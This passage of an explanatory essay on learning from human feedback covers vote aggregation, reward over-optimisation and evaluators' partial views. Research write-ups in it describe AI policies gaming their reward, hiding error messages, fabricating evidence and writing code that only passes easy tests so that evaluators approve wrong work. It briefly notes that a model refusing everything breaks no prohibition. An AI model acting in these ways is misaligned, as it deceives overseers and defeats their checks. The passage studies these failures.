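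Adding prohibitions shrinks the set of permitted answers but doesn't make the remaining ones good. A model that refuses every request breaks no rule against lies, malware or leaked secrets. A condolence letter can avoid every listed fault and still give no comfort. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. The evidence supports this division where a reliable check exists, but not the general claim that prohibitions are easier to learn.

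### Whose principles, and who applies them

Defenders of preferences can point out that somebody has to interpret a principle before a model can learn from it. "Don't foster unhealthy reliance" doesn't specify how many late-night conversations are too many. Developers need people, or models standing in for them, to judge whether particular answers comply, and those judges can be as easy to mislead as any other evaluator. OpenAI asks its models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as their letter, which leaves even more to interpretation. Even with written principles, then, judges can still mistake a bad answer for a good one. But they know what to look for, and others can check their judgements against the principles.

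Someone's preferences also determine which principles go into the document. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's constitution* that Askell wrote most of the text, with contributions from many people at Anthropic and elsewhere, and from several Claude models. OpenAI used public input for its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec, but *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" among its objectives, alongside helping users and preventing serious harm. The blogger thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever controls the highest level of authority can change the rules beneath it.

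Neither process comes close to the agreement among all affected people that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. If developers appeal instead to what people would agree to, they have to predict those people's judgements, and can easily mistake their own judgements for other people's. Preference training has a similar problem, since a company must decide how to combine evaluators' judgements when they disagree. A published document at least lets outsiders see some of these choices.

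The most serious objection is paternalism. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override an adult's clear instruction about her own dinner, but obeying would break a commitment she made because she expected to be tempted. Both responses fit the ideal of a good assistant, which is supposed to respect her autonomy and also to put her values ahead of her immediate requests.

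Preferentists have no easy answer either. Going by her present preference means disregarding her earlier request, while going by her considered preference requires someone to work out what that is. The assistant could reasonably compromise by reminding her of the earlier request, asking whether she has changed her mind, and accepting her answer. When only her dinner is at stake, a mistaken order does less harm than an assistant that claims to know her values better than she does.

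That compromise assumes that Alice changed her mind on her own. Carroll and colleagues also consider an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She then asks for fast food and is truly satisfied when it arrives. Deferring to her no longer protects her autonomy in the same way, because the assistant helped produce the request. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what Alice would have wanted without the assistant, which her rating of the meal can't show.

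## How well a learned reward represents the judgements behind it

Developers who train on written principles still need judges to compare answers, and often fit a reward model to those comparisons. The fitted model can mispredict the judges' preferences, sometimes in ways that more data wouldn't correct. Its predictions can also become less accurate later, once the policy produces answers unlike any the judges saw.

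### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. This is harmless when every episode lasts equally long, but it can change which behaviour is best when episode lengths vary. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal, so a 3-step route scores −3 and a 10-step detour scores −10. Adding 2 points to every step changes these scores to 3 and 10, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. People's choices between clips of equal length fit both reward functions equally well.

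Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiments, and suspect it is one reason researchers often make every episode the same length. The problem doesn't arise when a language model receives one reward for a whole answer, because that reward includes the constant only once, however long the answer is.

A perfectly consistent evaluator can make the reward harder to recover. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A consistent evaluator always prefers a clip of the win to a clip of the safe action, and the safe action to the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 on average with the smaller prize and +0.5 with the larger one, so the best policy depends on the size of the prize, which can't be inferred from her choices. If she made occasional mistakes, and made fewer when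 the difference in value was larger, we could use the frequency of her mistakes to estimate that difference.

The standard formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected during it. Knox and colleagues think people judge how good the decisions were, and propose a measure called regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − [ reward during the clip + V(end) ]

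V is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from a given point. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100 and a scrape gives −5. In the first clip, a car that was safe speeds towards a wall until it can no longer avoid crashing, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, a car heading for a crash escapes with a scrape, the best result still possible. The first clip collects 0 and the second −5, so the standard formula favours the first. But the first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 and the second's is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0, so a person who judges by regret prefers the second.

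When Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare clips from a simple delivery game, regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and assuming regret also produced policies that matched people's preferences better. People can judge by regret only if they recognise the best available decision, which is less plausible in fields they don't know well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by summed reward. The network then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and training treats that as the reward.

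Regret and summed reward predict the same choice between two complete answers to one prompt, because both answers start from the same point and leave no more reward to collect. The difference between regret and summed reward matters for robots and for anyone who judges an agent's work halfway through.

### When evaluators disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the evaluator's identity, the criterion she was applying, or the day of the week. Developers usually pool comparisons without identifying the evaluators, so the reward model has to give a single score to an answer that some people like and others don't.

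Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method settles such disagreements by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row of the table gives the share of evaluators who prefer one answer to each of the others.

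| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C, but B has the highest total when each answer's shares from its two comparisons are added. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They predict that 58% of evaluators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The best fit matches the total of each answer's real shares, but the formula can't also match every pair. A policy trained hard on these scores will give answer B nearly every time.

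That may be a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks B first or second and 40% of evaluators rank A last. But without C, the same evaluators would prefer A to B by 60 to 40, so the result depends on which other answers the developer happened to include. Evaluators can also exploit the rule. If the majority pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win.

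Comparisons also count every preference equally, however strong it is. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and slightly dislike reading about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including the information lowers the wellbeing of each of these customers by 1 and raises that of each of the other 20% by 10, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The assistant still learns to leave the information out, because 80% of customers prefer answers without it.

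No method that sees only comparisons affected by hidden context can always recover the average value of each answer. The standard method does rank answers by their average value if hidden context produces the same spread of opinion for each answer, independently of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always safer, because it could put a few people with extreme preferences in control.

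### Cycles that no score can represent

The stamp collector with circular preferences was inconsistent, but a group can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would need to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

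*REBEL* (2024) argues that such cycles become much more likely as the number of options grows, and a language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers. But a three-answer example can't show how often cycles affect real preference data.

### Repairs and what they cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, the reward model learns an average and a variance for each answer. In another, it assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution signals that people disagreed or applied different criteria.

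They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They then gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a language model into helping with something harmful. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer, and how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

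| Reward model | Preferred harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Set of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of scores, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from ranking each answer by its 1st percentile, close to the worst score that the data supported. The distribution alone didn't help. This ranking was two points less accurate than the standard model, and it counts any disagreement between evaluators as a sign of danger, whether it's about a recipe for poison or a joke. The test covered only reward models and didn't include training a policy on them.

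Another approach is to choose the voting rule deliberately. Social choice theory studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for using it here. According to a later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the theory can identify when a training method provably violates a property that people want. One such property is that an option should win if it beats every other option head-to-head. Borda count does not guarantee this, as the 60/40 example shows.

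A rule with that property would pick A, which 40% of evaluators rank last, so somebody has to decide which fault is worse. Developers would also need to know more about who gave which judgement, or to collect many judgements on each pair. Elections usually have a short list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a language model, by contrast, has a vast number of possible answers and changes while developers are still collecting the votes.

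Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give up scores altogether. They train a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it can represent a cycle. They then look for a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent π′:

π* = the policy π with the largest value of [ minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′) ]

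This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither of two competing policies could gain by changing alone. In the three-way cycle, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Any policy that favoured one answer would lose to a policy that gave the answer two-thirds of people prefer to it. If one of the three groups grows slightly, the equilibrium shifts slightly, whereas a policy that maximises fitted scores switches to giving one answer every time. In the 60/40 example, the equilibrium is to give A every time.

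During training, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting model, so developers don't have to store all its earlier versions. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, their algorithm approaches the equilibrium in a simplified setting without a neural network. But each training step needs a second answer from an opponent. Users may also get different answers to the same question, which could be fine for a poem but confusing for medical advice. The preference model is still a learned network that can be wrong, and like the standard method, it doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

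In a summarising experiment by Munos and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 Large chose summaries from the best version of their method over those from an RLHF model about 60% of the time. They say the experiment wasn't meant to show that their method is better, because the two models learned from different kinds of network. Another of their policies, trained only to beat the starting model, did so 94% of the time but beat the RLHF model only 15% of the time. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) has since extended the approach to diffusion models, which are used mainly to generate images.

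### Measuring over-optimisation

A reward model can predict people's choices well on a fixed test and still be a poor guide for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations distinguish a reward model's accuracy from the quality of the policy trained with it. A test uses answers from an existing collection, while training searches for whatever answers score highest. Over-optimisation happens when this search raises the predicted score but lowers the answers' real quality.

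Measuring how well a learned reward represents human judgements takes a huge number of those judgements, because people have to assess the policy repeatedly as training proceeds. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and scored the results with the gold model.

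They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d rises very slowly as n grows. The gold score followed these curves:

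best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The score starts at 0. The coefficients a and b are fitted to the data separately for each method. (They are α and β in the paper, where β isn't the optimisation strength.) In both formulas, a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n, the gold score is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls to 0 at d = 10. At that point the answers are no better than the starting model's, although the smaller reward model keeps predicting improvement. In general, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both.

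These illustrative distances are very large, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per prompt. It also predicted the results well when they tested up to 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. With their smaller reward models, the gold score peaked and then fell within the range they tested.

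For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak is at about 2.7 and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so distance can't be used to compare the two methods.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

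### Why quality falls

Random errors alone would not produce these curves. Suppose the learned reward equals the true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Among answers with a high learned reward, the expected true value is

average true value + (learned reward − average learned reward) × Var(true value) / [ Var(true value) + Var(error) ]

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of real improvement, so the reward model overestimates the improvement, but more optimisation still helps.

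Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the examples the model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for instance, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The Pong agent that played endless rallies failed in a similar way.

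They give an example of best-of-n with a small reward model and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers sampled | Answer chosen | Reward model | Gold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

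The reward model's score rises steadily from top to bottom, while the gold score goes up and down, as it often does for a single question. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many questions. The gold model defines quality in the experiment, but it is also a network that makes errors. For example, it scores the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do.

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), one sign of over-optimisation is that the learned reward rises from one step to the next while an independent assessment falls. This test can miss exploits that are present from the start or that raise the score without changing quality.

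Collecting new comparisons during training should help here too. If developers divide a run of length d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round helps less. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on new feedback also slowed over-optimisation, but the gains shrank with each round.

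### Rare errors that defeat the KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the starting model, but a policy can change its average reward enormously without moving far. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

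Suppose the chance that an answer from the starting model has an error above t is 1/t², so one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A new policy could give one of these answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the starting model. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more (1% of at least 1,000), with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the policy instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward still rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence drops to about 0.00015. Using rarer and larger errors in this way can make the penalty arbitrarily small, whatever weight the developers give it. Nearly all the policy's answers are still the starting model's, so they are no better than before.

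The same trick fails if the error is instead light-tailed, with a probability of e^(−t) of exceeding t. Answers with errors above 1,000 are then so rare that giving them 1% of the time produces a divergence of about 9.9. The penalty rises with the reward, as developers would hope.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value of answers without limit if that value has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. But the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that real errors don't meet these conditions, and Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice.

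Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of text written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. For random strings of tokens, the distribution of scores was less clear for the larger reward model, but consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model would score very highly. Giving the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and produced a divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence.

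So this kind of catastrophic failure is mathematically possible, but these two models didn't show it. Even with heavy-tailed errors, the proof establishes only that such a policy exists, and training may not find it. Developers can also rule out the failure by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues worry more about future rewards, because many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

### Newer models and more data

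Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the policy's answers to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports the same rise and fall in quality across training methods and model sizes.

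Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest achievable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) )

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. With few comparisons, a larger K adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation, so K should grow only as fast as log M.

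They tested the part about data with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 served as the gold standard, and they fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to its labels. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the largest gain from best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in this gain. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it accounted for about 95% to 96%, and a plain logarithm fitted just as well for the smallest reward model.

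If the formula holds, extra data helps extremely slowly. Multiplying √(log M) by 1.4 requires squaring M, the number of comparisons. The first such increase would take a developer from 600 comparisons to 360,000, and the second to about 130 billion. Developers may get more from choosing comparisons better, but the theory doesn't cover this because it assumes that nobody picks pairs based on earlier results. The experiment selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so it's weaker evidence about the results of reinforcement learning.

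Other researchers try to make training less dependent on any one reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, those that correlate well enough with the true one. This resembles how the robot avoided lava by planning for the worst of several likely reward functions. The policy may likewise be too cautious, and someone has to judge how strong the correlation needs to be.

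In the experiments with a gold reward model, labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say this leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, because real evaluators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they want.

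## How policies come to look better than they are

An evaluator can judge everything she sees correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour because she can't see everything that happened. The simplest example is the robot hand in OpenAI's 2017 post, which won comparisons by moving between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth. But someone first had to notice that the hand was holding nothing and work out which visual cue would reveal it. Both steps are harder with an agent that installs software or reads web pages, since much of its work happens where the user never looks.

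### A theory of partial views

Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse what RLHF does in such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, the agent sees the full state of its environment, but the evaluator sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. From this she forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the observation. She values a run at its average value under that belief, and her choices between runs follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developers fit their reward model as if she had seen the full state.

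With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns how good each run looks to her. Training therefore maximises J_obs, a policy's average value as it appears to the evaluator, although what she wants is a high J, its average true value. The two are related by

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the policy's runs, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates them. A run counts as zero in E⁺ if she doesn't overestimate it, and as zero in E⁻ if she doesn't underestimate it.

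Lang and colleagues compare the policy that wins the most approval with the policy that is truly best, and define two ways the approved policy can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the approved policy more (higher E⁺) and approves of it more (higher J_obs). In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the approved policy less (lower E⁻), but it performs worse (lower J).

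Overjustification gives people more information but takes time or effort away from the task. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor gets a fuller picture of it, but they have no time left to plan the next step.

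### Three policies and a blank screen

Suppose an agent carries out a task that succeeds 60% of the time, where success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The evaluator sees only the screen and takes a blank screen to mean an 80% chance of success, so she values it at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

The agent could follow any of three policies. A quiet, honest policy prints nothing when it succeeds and an error message when it fails. A second policy also prints a report of each success, which lowers the reward by 1 because it clutters the screen. A third hides its error messages, which lowers the reward for each failure by another 2 because the user learns of the failure later.

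| Policy | True value (J) | Value to the evaluator (J_obs) | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and honest | 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Reports its successes | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides its errors | 3.2 | 7 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

The quiet policy has a true value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, but the evaluator scores it at 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 5 = 2.2 because each success looks worth only 7 to her. Reporting successes lowers the true value to 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 5 = 3.4. The evaluator also scores this policy at 3.4, because she knows what happened in every run. The policy that hides its errors has a true value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 7 = 3.2, but the evaluator scores it at 7 because its screen is always blank.

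Ranking the policies by human approval gives the reverse of their true order. Training would select the policy that hides its errors, which is a case of deceptive inflation. If the agent could not hide errors, training would instead select the policy that reports its successes, which is overjustification.

The quiet policy is the best of the three, but it never ranks first, however suspicious the evaluator is of a blank screen. If she thinks a blank screen means success with probability q, she values it at 15q − 5. The policy that hides its errors earns this on every run, while the quiet policy earns it on only 60% of runs and gets −5 on the rest. When q is below 0.56, the policy that reports its successes scores higher than both.

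### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem applies when the policy that wins the most approval is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not win the most approval. The most approved policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one.

The proof compares the approved policy with the truly best one. The approved policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger. That difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so the approved policy must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

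This result rests on the assumptions that the same state always produces the same observation, that the comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. It also assumes a single evaluator who has fixed preferences and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Real people don't behave this way, but Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The result also applies to DPO, which fits a policy to the same judgements.

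The theorem doesn't establish how often approval and true value differ, by how much, or which of the two failures will occur. If evaluators can see enough, the same policy may be best by both measures, in which case the theorem implies neither failure.

Lang and colleagues analyzed an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. In one case, the agent can suppress error messages. A visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −(5 + r), where r is the extra harm of hiding it. If the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is some probability that the agent hid a failure, and that otherwise it never tried, which is worth 0. Hiding a failure looks better to her than showing it if that probability is below 5/(5 + r). When r is 2, showing the failure looks better only if she thinks there is more than a 71% chance that a missing message means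 a hidden failure.

In the other case, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent prints a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to see. The agent learns to print the log unless she is willing enough to take silence as a sign of success. Then it learns to skip the installation altogether, because silence earns good marks without the risk of a visible failure. If the installation has even odds of success and the log carries a penalty of 1, the agent switches when she gives silence a 30% chance of meaning success. Lang and colleagues trained policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the policies switched where the formulas predicted in the first case and in all but four settings in the second.

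A policy can do all of this without intending to deceive. Lang and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and their definition of deceptive inflation only compares averages. The robot hand meets this second definition without any concept of a camera or an evaluator, because training keeps whatever movements win comparisons. A policy that does plan to mislead could also meet it, so the theorem isn't evidence either way about what goes on inside an agent.

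### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

The theorem applies to developers who ignore the evaluator's limited view. An evaluator who knew exactly which policy she was judging, and reasoned perfectly about it, would score it correctly. If she knew that the agent was following the quiet policy, she would value a blank screen at 10 and score the policy at 4. If she knew that it was hiding its errors, she would value a blank screen at 3.2, also the true figure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

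Developers could instead model her beliefs and work backwards from her choices. Suppose they know that she takes a blank screen to mean an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of an ordinary failure. Her comparisons show that a blank screen is worth 12 more to her than an error message. If failure is set at −5, a blank screen is worth 7, so the value of success, S, satisfies 0.8S − 0.2 × 5 = 7. This gives S = 10, and the developers have recovered what she wants even though she never saw a success directly.

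Modelling an evaluator's beliefs is not enough to recover her values when two outcomes with unknown values look the same to her. Suppose she thinks a blank screen has an 80% chance of meaning success, with value S, and a 20% chance of meaning a hidden failure, with value H. She then values the blank screen at 0.8S + 0.2H. The true values, S = 10 and H = −7, make this 6.6, but so do S = 6 and H = 9. An agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors, even though the developers had modelled her beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and more of the same feedback cannot remove it.

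The researchers tested the correction on four versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. The theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain in one of those three, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

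Finding out what a person believes is harder. Beliefs differ between evaluators, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea and shows that developers wouldn't need to write out the enormous table of beliefs, because training only needs the entries for particular cases. If the evaluator's only limitation is that she can't see everything, the paper proposes giving the network that models her beliefs only what she could see.

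### Testing human evaluators

Evaluators can also miss available information because they lack the time to look at it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats this as another partial view, in which a person judges an agent from a fraction of its record.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO and hired people to check the models' work from before and after training. The evaluators did not know which was which.

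One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both datasets came with answers or tests that people had prepared without a time limit, so Wen and colleagues could measure correctness separately from approval.

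For the questions, they used two reward models in turn. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work that evaluators accepted, before and after |
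|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only items that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, reports that with the Chatbot Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

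Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had persuaded them. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument could start by supporting one answer and finish by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and included convincing statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

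Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain why they accepted more wrong work. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness rose and evaluators' acceptance of wrong work increased far less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

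Researchers tried using a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect bad code from a programming model trained with RLHF. The probe did little better than chance, although similar probes had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The RLHF-trained model may have had no internal sign of misleading anyone, or the probe may have looked for the wrong one.

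### How far to trust the result

The most serious objection is to the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and report "major bugs" that made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

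Wen and colleagues list the question, the possible answers and the argument as inputs to their task-specific reward model, but not the passage. This is a weakness because the reward model couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so the policy lost no reward by inventing evidence. A developer who wanted accurate answers about a text would normally include the text in the reward model's input.

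The human results still show that these models misled these evaluators. The dispute is over whether ordinary RLHF would have produced such models. Chandna and colleagues say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. A failed replication of one experiment doesn't settle whether the others hold up, but they need to be retested before anyone relies on their numbers.

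The evaluators also had only three minutes, although a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Before any RLHF, they were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about evaluators who can check an answer properly. Wen and colleagues reply that people who give feedback on public websites often spend only about a minute on it. They screened their evaluators and paid more for correct decisions, but they tested only one level of skill in each task, and they say that evaluators with more or less skill might give different results.

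The programming experiment used the two easiest tests in place of human feedback during training. Their results had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, not much lower than the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, so they were a fair substitute. But a policy that passes two easy tests with a faulty program has exploited a written check, as o3 did in METR's tests. The new finding is that the policy's programs also passed tests that evaluators wrote later.

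### Claims a customer can't check

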